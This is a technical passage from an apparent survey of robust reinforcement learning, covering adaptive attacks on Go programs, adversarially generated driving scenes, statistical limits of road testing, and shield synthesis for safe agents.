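Learned adversaries also need tuning. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) trained six agents, each with a different defence, and tried 432 settings of one learned attack on each. The strongest 5% of settings overlapped little between agents, so a setting that defeats one defence may do little against another. A researcher who tunes an attack on one agent and reuses it on the next may therefore greatly overestimate the second agent's robustness. Researchers can avoid this by using an *adaptive attack*, which is found through a new search against the agent with its defence already in place.

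### Adaptive attacks on Go programs

The board game Go allows a clean test of this because an attacker can only make legal moves and one side's gain is the other's loss, so playing robustly and playing well should not conflict. KataGo, an open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) nevertheless describes an adversary that beat KataGo in 97% of games, even though it loses to human amateurs. The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captures the ring. People can easily learn to spot this *cyclic attack*.

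In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested three defences. Their attackers could play against a fixed copy of the defended program and query its network on any position, but could not see the network's weights. Go programs search through possible continuations before each move, and the researchers measured the amount of search in *visits*. KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits.

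KataGo's developers built the first defence by starting a small share of its training games from examples of the cyclic attack. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker. The attacker then trained further against the defended program, using 8% as much computation as the defence, and won up to 92% of games. Another attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits with a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

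The second defence was nine rounds of adversarial training. In each round, the program learned to beat the current attacker, and the attacker then learned to beat the improved program. The final program could beat every attacker from the earlier rounds. But the last attacker, trained with 26% of the program's training computation, won 90% of games against it, and still won 42% when the program used 65,536 visits per move. A separately trained attacker, with less than 5% of the program's computation, won 81% of games at 512 visits.

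For the third defence, the researchers replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a *vision transformer*, which processes the whole board at once. The resulting program lost 78% of games to a retrained attacker at 65,536 visits.

The researchers point out in *Beyond the Board*, their own summary of the work, that the defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, whereas the original attacker had beaten the undefended KataGo almost every time at that number of visits. This protection depended on deep search, though. At 256 visits, the same attacker was quicker at learning to win than the original attacker had been against the undefended program.

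Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders against known attacks. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a program might become fully robust if it trained against enough attacks, or if it generalised better from each one. In their tests, the defended programs generalised poorly, losing to new versions of the cyclic attack after seeing many others. KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, noted that the attack on the vision transformer and the separately trained attack were both still cyclic attacks.

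### Disturbances outside the perturbation set

The new Go attacks followed the same rules as the old ones, but on the road or in a hospital, the disturbance may be of a kind that training never included. The minimax objective compares policies only on disturbances in the perturbation set. Two policies can score the same on all of those and behave completely differently outside the set, and the objective does not favor either.

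The car behind the lorry shows how little margin this can leave. The policy that allows for sensor errors of up to 2 metres brakes at a reading of 14.5 metres. If the error is 4 metres, the car hits the lorry at a relative speed of 4 m/s. If the sensor is perfect but a wet road limits braking to 3 m/s², it hits the lorry at about 3.6 m/s. Training on false readings does not prepare the agent for the wet road, because the readings there are correct and it is the braking that has changed.

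Li and colleagues describe two earlier attacks that succeeded against robustly trained agents. In 2023, Korkmaz found that such agents were still vulnerable to changes along certain directions in the image. These directions affect many different policies, so an attacker can use them without knowing the particular policy. In 2024, Liang and colleagues did further damage with errors that were correlated from one moment to the next. If correlated errors also stay within the permitted size, they belong to the perturbation set, and their success means that training did not cover the worst case. Many ordinary faults produce correlated errors, such as a dirty lens or a badly calibrated glucose sensor, which may read too high for days.

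An adversary can also prevent an agent from taking certain actions, just as a brake failure prevents a car from braking. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an adversary blocked some of the moves available to agents in small poker games. One agent's average reward fell from −0.06 before the attack to −1.9. In a comparison of simple defences, agents under attack scored −2.45 with standard training, −1.82 with one defence based on randomness and −2.64 with another. The margins of error were between 0.3 and 0.6, so neither defence clearly helped.

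Two studies that used the same driving simulator suggest how much the choice of disturbance matters. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), a benchmark for attacks and defences, falsified the sensor readings of three agents driving on a simulated motorway. Without any defence, all three kept about 97% or more of their normal score. One scored exactly 100% in every test, as it would if it ignored its observations. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) left the sensor readings unchanged and trained other vehicles to disrupt the victim's driving. These vehicles had no part in the victim's task and could see only part of the scene, but they reduced its success rate by 80% on the motorway and by 40% at an intersection. The two studies used different agents and measures, so the comparison is rough, but a motorway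 agent that passes a test of sensor attacks may still do badly when another car drives awkwardly.

### When nobody is attacking

The Go results are good evidence that adversarial training leaves weaknesses behind, but they don't show how often those weaknesses would matter in traffic or in treatment. The attackers in Go played an enormous number of games against a fixed opponent to find a weakness, whereas the conditions created by weather, worn sensors and patients' bodies aren't chosen to exploit one. A policy with a weakness that a determined attacker can exploit 90% of the time may run into it by chance only once in 10 million trips. That would still be a failure every ten days for a fleet that makes a million trips a day, but an engineer can't work out how often the policy will fail by chance from the attacker's success rate.

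The natural return matters more when attacks are rare. Under random noise in HalfCheetah, the ordinary policy earned 4,463 and the worst-case policy earned 1,363. The ordinary policy has a higher average return than the worst-case policy unless the strongest attack is present in more than about 74% of episodes. The bilevel policy gives up much less natural return, and its average exceeds the ordinary policy's once attacks occur in more than about 6% of episodes. A dosing policy that treats every patient worse to withstand a very rare attack may do more harm than it prevents, although averages can hide rare disasters.

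Filters that clean up sensor readings at run time can have the same problem. Mohan and colleagues tested several of them in 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence. In a spacecraft-landing game, replacing each reading with the average of the last three raised one agent's score under attack from 59% of normal to 75%. Attacks barely affected the motorway agent trained with the same algorithm, but the averaging filter cut its score to about 54%, and a filter meant to detect attacks cut it to about 16%. The delay from averaging may be part of the reason. For a car closing on a lorry at 10 metres per second, with ten readings a second, a three-reading average overstates the gap by a metre. The benchmark's attacks were also not designed to get around the filters, so an adaptive attack could do more damage.

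Even when nobody is hostile, an adversary can help by creating situations that would otherwise be too rare in training, but those situations have to be believable. Real drivers make mistakes and compete for space, but they seldom wreck their own cars to make someone else crash. In games that reward cooperation, an unrestricted adversary can bring the score to zero by sabotaging its own side, which teaches its partner nothing. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) therefore trains adversaries that avoid such self-sabotage. These adversaries still found weaknesses in fixed policies, and agents that trained against them were harder to exploit.

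## Training and testing driving policies on generated near-crashes

A believable dangerous situation for a driving policy usually involves another road user doing something rare but possible, such as cutting in too close. Recordings of real traffic contain few such moments. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) explains why this makes learning so slow. Training adjusts a network in a direction estimated by averaging over a batch of recorded moments. If one moment in a million is dangerous, a batch of 1,000 has a 0.1% chance of containing one. The other batches contain almost no information about how to avoid a crash, but they still add noise to the estimate.

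Liu and Feng prove that leaving out the uneventful moments does not change the average direction and, in this example, cuts the variance of the estimate by a factor of at least a million. Unfiltered recordings would therefore have to be at least a million times longer to give the same precision. The proof assumes that the effects of the uneventful moments cancel out on average, and that a dangerous moment typically has no more influence on the network than an ordinary one. The problem also gets worse as the policy improves, because its failures become rarer.

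### Rewriting a recorded scene

*Closed-loop adversarial training* generates the missing near-crashes. The program loads a few seconds of recorded traffic into a simulator and lets the policy drive one of the cars. A model trained on real vehicle movements generates alternative paths for another vehicle, and the adversary selects one that is likely to be dangerous. For example, a vehicle that kept its lane in the recording may now cut in. The policy drives the altered scene and learns from the result, the adversary adapts to the improved policy, and the cycle repeats. The objective is still minimax, with the paths of other vehicles as the perturbation set.

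ADV-0, the method in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), does this in a simulator called MetaDrive, using scenes from a public dataset of the robotaxi company Waymo. Earlier adversaries often aimed only at collisions. ADV-0's adversary tries to lower the car's whole return, so it also finds scenes in which the car leaves its route or stalls at an intersection. The ideal adversary chooses a path $Y$ with probability

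$$P(Y) \propto p(Y)\, e^{-J(Y)/\tau}$$

where $p(Y)$ is the path's probability in ordinary traffic, $J(Y)$ is the car's return if the other vehicle takes that path, and $\tau$ is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the other vehicle keeps its lane 90% of the time, which gives the car a return of 50, and cuts in 10% of the time, which gives a return of 30. At a temperature of 10 the adversary cuts in 45% of the time, and at 5 it does so 86% of the time. Near zero it always picks the worst path, and at very high temperatures it behaves like ordinary traffic. Both extremes produced worse policies than a setting in between.

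Simulating every candidate path would take too long, so the program compares each path with the routes the car recently drove in the same scene and estimates the return from how they would interact. In a check against full simulations, these estimates ranked pairs of paths correctly 80% of the time. The program then trains the path generator on such pairs to raise the probability of the more damaging path, while penalising departures from ordinary traffic.

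The table gives crash rates and the share of the route completed, both as percentages averaged over six learning algorithms with five training runs each. CAT is an earlier method whose adversary aims to cause collisions.

| Policy trained on | Recorded traffic | ADV-0's adversary | CAT's adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 20.9 / 69.2 | 37.4 / 62.2 | 36.8 / 64.2 |
| CAT's adversary | 18.3 / 72.0 | 33.2 / 66.0 | 31.3 / 66.7 |
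| ADV-0's adversary | 15.9 / 74.2 | 28.9 / 69.5 | 27.1 / 70.4 |

Policies trained with ADV-0 crashed less often against CAT's adversary than policies trained against that adversary. They also did best against two other adversaries that were not used in their training, so the improvement was not specific to one opponent. The training did not make them worse in ordinary traffic, whereas plain worst-case training made the robots worse in ordinary conditions. One possible reason is that these policies still drove poorly, so any extra variety in training helped.

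The researchers also picked out rare and dangerous scenes from the real recordings. When other vehicles reacted to the car, the near-miss rate was 63% for policies trained with ADV-0, 83% for those trained with CAT and 90% for those trained on recorded traffic alone. These situations occurred on real roads, but the policies were tested on them only in the simulator.

A theorem relates the return in generated traffic to the return on real roads:

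$$J_{\text{real}} \ge J_{\text{adv}} - \frac{\gamma\sqrt{2}}{1-\gamma}\,V_{\max}\sqrt{D}$$

Here $V_{\max}$ is the highest value any state can have, and $D$ measures how far the generated traffic departs from ordinary traffic (the average *Kullback–Leibler divergence*). With a discount factor of 0.99, the deduction is about $140\,V_{\max}\sqrt{D}$. It exceeds the highest possible return unless $D$ is below about 0.00005, which is the divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads 50.5% of the time. An adversary that cuts in often enough to be useful will depart from ordinary traffic much further than that, so the evidence for ADV-0 is experimental.

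### Crashes that no driver could avoid

An adversary designed to cause collisions may create some that no policy could prevent. For example, if a lorry 60 metres ahead brakes at 4 m/s² and stops after 50 metres, the car has 110 metres in which to stop. It needs 112.5 metres, even if it brakes at the same rate and starts at the same instant as the lorry. Only steering can avoid the collision, and a vehicle in the next lane may rule that out.

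In such a scene every action brings a large penalty, so the agent learns little about which action is better. Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, argue that these scenes push a policy towards overcautious driving, so it makes less progress in ordinary traffic. They call a scene *solvable* if at least one policy can get through it safely. Nobody can try every policy, so they use a rule-based expert that knows exactly where every other vehicle will go. They treat a scene as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of the route.

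This test can be wrong in both directions. The expert responds to threats by braking or accelerating, so it may fail in a scene that a well-timed swerve would solve. It may also brake for a vehicle that no ordinary driver could have seen coming. *ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses no expert. It estimates from braking and steering limits whether any manoeuvre could still prevent a collision, and trains the adversary to find physically solvable scenes in which the policy fails. Fine-tuning on those scenes also lowered crash rates in simulation.

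Mei and colleagues trained their path generator to favor solvable scenes. This cut the number of candidate paths on which the expert failed from 606, about 4% of the total, to 20. The average time to collision at the most dangerous moment barely changed, at 0.58 seconds, so the scenes stayed about as dangerous. Ordinary adversarial training probably produces a share of unsolvable scenes higher than 4%, because the adversary selects the most dangerous candidates.

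The researchers then added a *curriculum*, a rule for choosing which scene to practise next. A second network predicts the chance that the current policy will succeed in each scene. Its inputs include a "behavioural fingerprint", the policy's actions in 149 standard situations. The program selects scenes in proportion to the predicted chance of failure, so a scene with a 20% chance of success comes up eight times as often as one with a 90% chance. The policy therefore practises mostly on scenes that it would probably fail but the expert can solve. Among the tenth of cases with the highest predicted chance of failure, 88.5% did end in failure.

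The next table again gives crash and completion rates in per cent.

| Training scenes | Ordinary test scenes | Adversarial test scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded only | 18.7 / 73.7 | 40.3 / 65.8 |
| CAT's adversary | 16.0 / 75.7 | 35.8 / 67.7 |
| Solvable scenes, chosen at random | 14.8 / 77.8 | 33.3 / 70.1 |
| Solvable scenes with the curriculum | 11.8 / 79.3 | 31.4 / 71.7 |

These results only weakly support the claim that unsolvable scenes damage ordinary driving. Training with CAT's unrestricted adversary improved ordinary driving compared with training on recorded scenes alone. Removing the unsolvable scenes raised completion by a further 2 percentage points and lowered crashes by about 1 point, but crash rates varied by more than that between training runs. The curriculum made a larger difference, and it also brought the crash rate below 16% after 564,000 simulation steps, compared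 with 950,000 for CAT.

These experiments all used MetaDrive, with 382 training scenes and 98 test scenes. The test scenes were new to the policies, but Mei and colleagues report only one adversarial test setting, so their results are weaker evidence about unfamiliar adversaries than ADV-0's. Even the best policy crashed in roughly one in eight ordinary nine-second scenes, or about once a minute. Policies trained for at most a million steps, or 28 hours of driving at ten decisions a second, which is far less than those of Sisask and colleagues. It is still unknown whether a policy that already drives well would gain as much.

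A near miss is a dangerous scene in which the policy avoided a crash, so it contains an example of what to do. According to University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026), near misses are a thousand times as common as crashes in simulated tests, and training on both works better than training on crashes alone. Henry Liu, who directs the university's Mcity test track, describes a "seesaw problem" in which training fixes one weakness and another appears later. The university reports a 90% improvement in safety performance from tests with a physical vehicle at Mcity, although a test track is far simpler than public roads.

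### Sensor attacks at a few critical moments

The adversary in CARRL (criticality-aware robust reinforcement learning) falsifies the car's observations at a few moments and does not change the traffic. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, reason that driving errors are usually harmless and are dangerous only at certain moments. Their simulated car has to turn left across traffic within 30 steps, and the adversary may attack in at most five of them. The adversary chooses when to attack and a target acceleration for the car. A separate calculation then looks for a small sensor error that will produce that acceleration.

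The adversary earns reward only for a crash, while the car earns reward for speed and loses reward for crashing. Because attacks are rare, the program stores the attacked moments separately and draws half of each training batch from them. It also applies a smoothness penalty only at those moments.

The permitted error applies to each of the 26 numbers the policy receives. "Best rival" is the lowest collision rate among six other methods.

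| Permitted error | CARRL: collisions | CARRL: turns completed | Best rival: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 3.7% | 96.3% | 31.8% |
| 0.05 | 4.4% | 95.6% | 50.5% |
| 0.07 | 38.7% | 61.3% | 61.3% |

CARRL's advantage is large, but its collision rate rises almost ninefold when the permitted error grows from 0.05 to 0.07. Its policy also drives more slowly. Without attacks, neither CARRL nor an ordinary learner crashed, but CARRL averaged 11.0 metres per second and the ordinary learner 13.0. Some of CARRL's protection may come from this lower speed.

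The attacks in the table came from the same kind of adversary that CARRL had trained against, which gives CARRL an advantage over its rivals. Wei and colleagues also tested CARRL against a version of that adversary that could attack at every step. In that test, CARRL crashed less often than a variant trained on continuous attacks, but it also completed slightly fewer turns, so more of its runs must have ended with the car still waiting. The experiments varied traffic density but used a single intersection in one simulator, SUMO.

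### How much a test without failures can show

Suppose a policy passes $n$ independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the probability of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. A rate that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time is hard to believe, so the highest rate still compatible with the record at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

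This *rule of three* is the source of the earlier figure of 3 crashes per 1,000 trips.

Human drivers in the United States cover close to 100 million miles between fatal crashes, according to the news article *Waymo driverless million mile safety compare human* (2023). A driverless fleet would therefore need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatal crash rate is no higher than the human rate. To show that its rate is half as high, it would need 600 million.

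Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271 million miles without a driver as of its September 2026 figures, according to Loupia (2026) in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Even if none of those miles had included a fatal crash, the rule would only exclude rates above 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is slightly worse than the human average. A single fatal crash, whoever caused it, changes the 3 in the rule to 4.74 and raises the limit to about 1.75. The fleet's total is growing quickly and may already have passed 300 million miles, which would be enough to exclude rates above 1 per 100 million if there had been no fatal crashes. A fleet with one fatal crash needs 474 million miles to exclude the same rates.

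Measuring the rate of more frequent events takes far less driving. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, or about 64 crashes, and 4.06 per million for human drivers. If the Waymo crashes were independent, the true rate probably lies between 1.0 and 1.6 per million miles, well below the human rate. Waymo (2026) also reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers over more than 220 million miles. Zipper's *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* argued in January 2026 that the question was still open. There has been too little driving to settle it for deaths alone, but robotaxis do better than human drivers in the data on less severe crashes.

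The rule also assumes that all trials come from the same conditions. New software or new roads may change the failure rate. Waymo compares its robotaxis with human drivers on surface streets, so these averages provide little evidence about freeways. In November 2026, Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide after repeated incidents in construction zones, as Sataua (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

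### From generated scenes to a failure rate on the road

Generated scenes produce failures much faster than road tests, but a crash rate of 31% in adversarial scenes does not mean that 31% of real trips end in a crash. The result depends on how often such scenes occur. Suppose a test has equal numbers of two kinds of scene:

| Scene | Frequency on the road | Chance of a crash in the scene | Crashes per 10 million miles |
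|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry brakes hard | Once in 10,000 miles | 0.1% | 1.0 |
| Vehicle cuts in very close | Once in 10 million miles | 30% | 0.3 |

The policy crashes in about 15% of the test scenes, and nearly all of those crashes involve the cut-in. On the road it would crash 1.3 times per 10 million miles, and more than three quarters of those crashes would involve the lorry. A developer who looked only at the test results would work on the cut-in, which is the less important problem.

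*Importance sampling* corrects for this. If scene $x$ has probability $p(x)$ on the road and $q(x)$ in the test, each crash in the test counts with weight $p(x)/q(x)$:

$$\Pr_{\text{road}}(\text{crash}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{crash in } x\}\right]$$

The estimate is correct on average only if the test can produce every kind of scene in which the policy might crash on the road. An adversary that always picks the worst path breaks this condition, because it never produces the milder scenes that also lead to crashes.

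The weights can also vary too much to be useful. If an adversary makes each of 20 successive manoeuvres twice as likely as it is in real traffic, a scene that contains all 20 has a weight of $1/2^{20}$, or about one millionth. A few scenes with much larger weights can then dominate the estimate. Liu and Feng warn that importance sampling becomes very inefficient in complicated scenes for similar reasons. An adversary that intervenes only at critical moments keeps the weights closer to 1. University of Michigan Engineering says its researchers' use of AI has helped cut the required test miles by 99.9%.

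The crash rates reported for CARRL, ADV-0 and the solvable-scene curriculum are not weighted by how likely each scene is on the road. They are useful for comparing policies on the same scenes, but not for estimating how often a policy would crash in real traffic. ADV-0's traffic model assigns a probability to each path, which could serve as a starting point for weights. But the model learned those probabilities from recordings with few dangerous moments, so they are least reliable for the rare paths that cause crashes.

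## Shields that rule out unsafe states in a known model

A shield can rule out all violations within a known model, whereas even a test without failures leaves some failure rate that it cannot exclude. The designer works out in advance which actions could lead to disaster. This calculation does not depend on the policy, so the policy can be any neural network.

### From computer chips to learning agents

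Shields come from *runtime enforcement*, which corrects a system's behaviour while it runs. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues introduced them for computer hardware in *Shield Synthesis* (2015). Their example is a traffic-light controller where a farm road crosses a highway. The controller may use car sensors, pedestrian buttons and the weather, which can make it too complicated to verify, but only three rules are critical. The lights must never be green for both roads, must be red for both when an emergency vehicle approaches, and must be red for both for a moment before green switches from one road to the other. A small circuit between the controller and the lights can enforce these rules whatever the controller does, so an engineer only needs to certify the circuit.

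Some earlier methods halted a program when it broke a rule, or held back its outputs until it was clear that they were harmless. A controller for traffic lights or for a car moving at 30 metres per second can't wait, so a shield has to replace a bad output immediately. It should also leave good outputs alone, because a circuit that kept both lights red would satisfy all three rules but stop all traffic. Könighofer, Alshiekh and colleagues, who developed the method further in 2017, also wanted the shield to hand back control as soon as possible.

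Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, attached a shield to a learning agent, both in training and in use. This shield needs a *safety model*, a simplified model of how the world may respond to each action. A rule for a drone, for example, may be about its position, which depends on the wind as well as the drone's actions. The traffic lights needed no such model because their rules are about the lights, which the circuit sets directly.

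### From a written rule to a game

Alshiekh and colleagues explain the construction with a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. The agent opens and closes the inflow valve and tries to save heating energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve has to stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

The designer first writes these rules in *temporal logic*, a notation for statements about sequences of events. $G$ means "always" and $X$ means "at the next step". With one step per second, the rule for closing the valve is

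$$G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{closed}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{closed} \wedge XXX\,\text{closed})\big)$$

If the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for the two steps after that. The method covers rules that, if broken, are broken at a definite moment. "The drone arrives within 30 minutes" is such a rule, but "the drone arrives eventually" is not, because it could still arrive after any delay.

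A program then turns the rules into an *automaton*, a simple machine that reads events one at a time and enters an error state when an event breaks a rule. Its states record the past information needed to check the rules. Six states are enough for the valve, which may have been open or closed for one, two or at least three seconds.

In the safety model, between 0 and 1 litre of water flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in when the valve is open. The model leaves out probabilities and heating costs, which the agent has to learn. Combining the automaton with the model gives a *product*, in which each state consists of a water level and a valve state. Six valve states and about 100 water levels make roughly 600 combinations, and the product in the paper has 602 states.

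Finally, the program treats the product as a game. The agent chooses the valve position, and the environment chooses any inflow and outflow that the model allows. The agent wins if the game never reaches the error state.

The solution accounts for what could happen over several seconds. The shield prevents the valve from opening above 93 litres, because once open, it must stay open for three seconds and could let in 6 litres. When the tank is nearly empty, the valve must stay open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank could lose another 3 litres if it closed.

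### Computing the winning region

The *winning region* contains every state from which the agent can stay safe for ever, whatever the modelled environment does. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes the standard way to find it, which works backwards from the unsafe states:

1. Start with all states that are not themselves unsafe.
2. In each remaining state, look for an action after which every possible response of the environment leads to a remaining state. Remove the states that have no such action.
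3. Repeat step 2 until a pass removes nothing.

If $W_k$ is the set that remains after pass $k$, and $\text{Post}(s,a)$ contains every state that the environment can choose after action $a$ in state $s$, then

$$W_{k+1} = \{\, s \in W_k : \text{Post}(s,a) \subseteq W_k \text{ for some action } a \,\}$$

Every pass except the last removes at least one state, so the procedure stops if the number of states is finite. The remaining set is called a *fixed point* because another pass would not change it. The computing time grows in proportion to the number of states and transitions.

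The article illustrates this with a drone flying among buildings in a southwest wind. A simpler example uses a grid of ten cells. At each step the drone hovers or moves one cell north, south, east or west. In columns 3 and 4, a gust from the west may carry it one cell east, whatever action it chose. Cell B5 contains a building and A5 a landing pad.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 (windy) | 4 (windy) | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
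| Row B (north) | safe | safe | removed in pass 2 | removed in pass 1 | building |
| Row A (south) | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe (landing pad) |

The first pass removes B4, because a gust there can carry the drone into the building whatever action the drone takes. The second pass removes B3, where a gust can carry the drone into B4. The third pass removes nothing, because the drone can hover in B2, which is out of the wind, and a gust in A3 or A4 only carries it towards the landing pad.

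The winning region therefore has seven cells. Within it, the shield blocks moves north from A3, A4 and A5, and the move east from B2, even though the building is three cells away from B2.

### Pre-shields and post-shields

Once the winning region $W$ is known, the permitted actions in a state $s$ are the actions $a$ for which $\text{Post}(s,a) \subseteq W$. A shield can enforce this in two ways.

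A *pre-shield* gives the policy a list of permitted actions before each decision. In B2, the list contains west, south and hover. A pre-shield requires a learning algorithm that accepts such a list.

A *post-shield* lets the policy choose from all actions, then replaces the choice if it is not permitted. If the policy chooses east in B2, the shield might make the drone hover instead. This works with any policy, including one that has finished training. The designer decides how to choose the replacement. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, suggest a fixed action such as braking, the permitted action with the lowest risk, or the permitted action that the policy itself rates highest. The choice of replacement can affect what the agent learns, but not safety within the model, because every permitted action keeps the agent in the winning region.

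### What the proof guarantees

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) precisely defines the two properties a shield should have. Let $\mathcal{T}(\pi)$ be the policy that results when the shield supervises policy $\pi$, and let Safe be the set of policies that have zero probability of reaching an unsafe state.

$$\text{Strong safety:}\quad \mathcal{T}(\pi) \in \text{Safe} \ \text{ for every policy } \pi$$

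$$\text{Strong permissiveness:}\quad \mathcal{T}(\pi) = \pi \ \text{ for every } \pi \in \text{Safe}$$

The first property means that every shielded policy is safe, even one that chooses its actions at random. Every state in the winning region has at least one permitted action, and every response to a permitted action leads to a state in the region. An agent that starts in the region therefore never leaves it, and the region contains no unsafe states.

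The second property means that the shield never interferes with a safe policy. It blocks an action only if some response by the environment could lead to a state that the algorithm removed, from which the environment can force a violation within a limited number of steps. If every response in the model can really occur, a policy that takes the action has some chance of a violation, however small. Heck and colleagues show that no shield can always have both properties once the designer accepts a limited risk.

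A shield's permissiveness also depends on the model. On a windless day, a policy that flies through B3 would never crash, but the shield would still block it because gusts are possible in the model.

The proof of safety has four premises:

- The model includes everything the environment can do. The drone model has no gusts from the south, and one of those could carry the drone from A4 into B4.
- The shield knows the true state. If a position error makes B2 look like B1, a move east seems harmless but takes the drone into B3.
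- The written rule covers what the designer cares about. A rule about buildings does not protect the drone from power lines.
- The agent starts in the winning region.

Simulations can make the second premise look easier to satisfy than it is. In one experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues, an agent playing a submarine game saw only the screen, while its shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen supply directly from the simulator. A real vehicle has to estimate such quantities from its sensors. In Pranger and Könighofer's software, the user writes the function that translates the agent's observations into states of the safety model, and a mistake in that function has the same effect as a faulty sensor.

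### A drone that tries to collide

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates an absolute guarantee with two drones in a grid. The agent flies one drone and must deliver a package without hitting the other drone or a building. The safety model treats the other drone as an opponent that tries to cause a collision, so the guarantee holds however that drone flies. The agent gains reward for reaching the target and loses reward for each step and any collision.

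The researchers compared learning with and without a pre-shield, averaging over five runs. The shielded agent never had a collision, in training or afterwards. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward, but it had many collisions first and took several times as long to learn.

The lack of collisions follows from the theorem's premises, which the researchers could satisfy in a grid world. The experiment therefore shows that the software works and that the agent can still do its job, but it provides no evidence about real drones. That the agent can still do its job is the less obvious result, because a shield that assumes a hostile opponent might have left it with no allowed moves.

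Pranger and Könighofer found something similar in a grid where the other agent followed a fixed patrol route. They designed their shield as if that agent could move in any way. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach its goal, while the unshielded one kept getting caught throughout training.

### When the worst case leaves no safe action

A slightly stronger opponent can make a task impossible. Suppose gusts in columns 3 and 4 of the drone's grid can come from any direction. The first pass again removes B4. The second removes B3 and also A4, where a gust from the south can now carry the drone into B4. The third removes A3. The landing pad is still safe for a drone already there, but one that starts in the west can no longer reach it, because every cell in columns 3 and 4 is now outside the winning region.

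In traffic, too, if the model allows any nearby car to swerve into the agent's lane at any moment, no normal driving is safe, and even a parked car can be hit. The article accepts that a drone may be unable to rule out a collision with aircraft that behave very irregularly. If no safe action exists, the article recommends lowering the safety requirement where possible.

The designer can also limit what the opponent can do, as with the earlier assumption about how hard the lorry can brake. A weaker opponent makes driving possible again, but the guarantee then covers fewer real events.

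Treating the environment as an opponent also ignores how likely each event is. Suppose the chance of a gust is 5% at each step. A drone that enters B3 and then heads south hits the building only if two gusts come in a row, which happens once in 400 attempts. The shield blocks this route just as it would one that always ended in a crash.

### How large the model can be

The algorithm takes time proportional to the size of the model, but the model grows very quickly with the number of things it describes. For the car behind the lorry, suppose the model covers gaps of up to 200 metres in half-metre steps and speeds of up to 40 metres per second in steps of 0.5. With 400 possible gaps and 80 possible speeds for each of the two vehicles, it has 400 × 80 × 80 = 2.56 million states. Adding a third vehicle with its own gap and speed multiplies this by 32,000, to about 82 billion, in a model that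 still leaves out steering, bends and pedestrians.

Designers therefore leave everything that doesn't affect safety out of the model. Goodall and colleagues give the example of Pac-Man, where the player collects coins while avoiding a ghost. Each coin is either there or gone, so 20 coins multiply the number of states by about a million, but they don't affect where the ghost can go. A shield can therefore use a model of the maze without coins.

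Alshiekh and colleagues shielded a simulated car as it learned to drive round a block. The shield tracked only which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall, and it took 2 seconds to compute. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. A model this simple works for fixed walls, but a model of moving traffic must include at least distances and speeds.

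According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the best methods can handle environments with billions of states, but real applications may need far more. The article cites the same 2020 work by Jansen and colleagues for both this figure and the removal of irrelevant features, so the models that a computer has to solve may be much smaller. A current tool for computing shields, by Pranger and Könighofer, stores every state individually. They say this limits it to small state spaces, and they plan to add *symbolic* methods, which describe many states at once with a formula.

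*Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) describes another approach, which splits the model into several smaller ones, computes shields for them in parallel and passes information between them. This is faster, and the combined shield remained effective in the paper's experiments.

Someone also has to write the model, which takes expertise in a specialised language. Pranger and Könighofer's software writes the model automatically for a family of grid worlds, so the model matches the simulator by construction. This works because a program already defines the grid world's rules, whereas no such program exists for a road or a patient.

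### Outside the winning region

If one of the premises fails, the agent may reach a state from which no course of action in the model is guaranteed to keep it safe. The shield must still permit or choose an action, but the safety proof no longer applies.

In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, behaviour that the model rules out counts as a win for the agent. If water flows into the tank at 3 litres a second, which is more than the model allows, the game moves to a state in which every action is allowed. This makes sense for the proof, because the shield only has to work in worlds that fit the model. In practice, though, it removes the protection when something unexpected happens, so a real system would need a separate way to respond.

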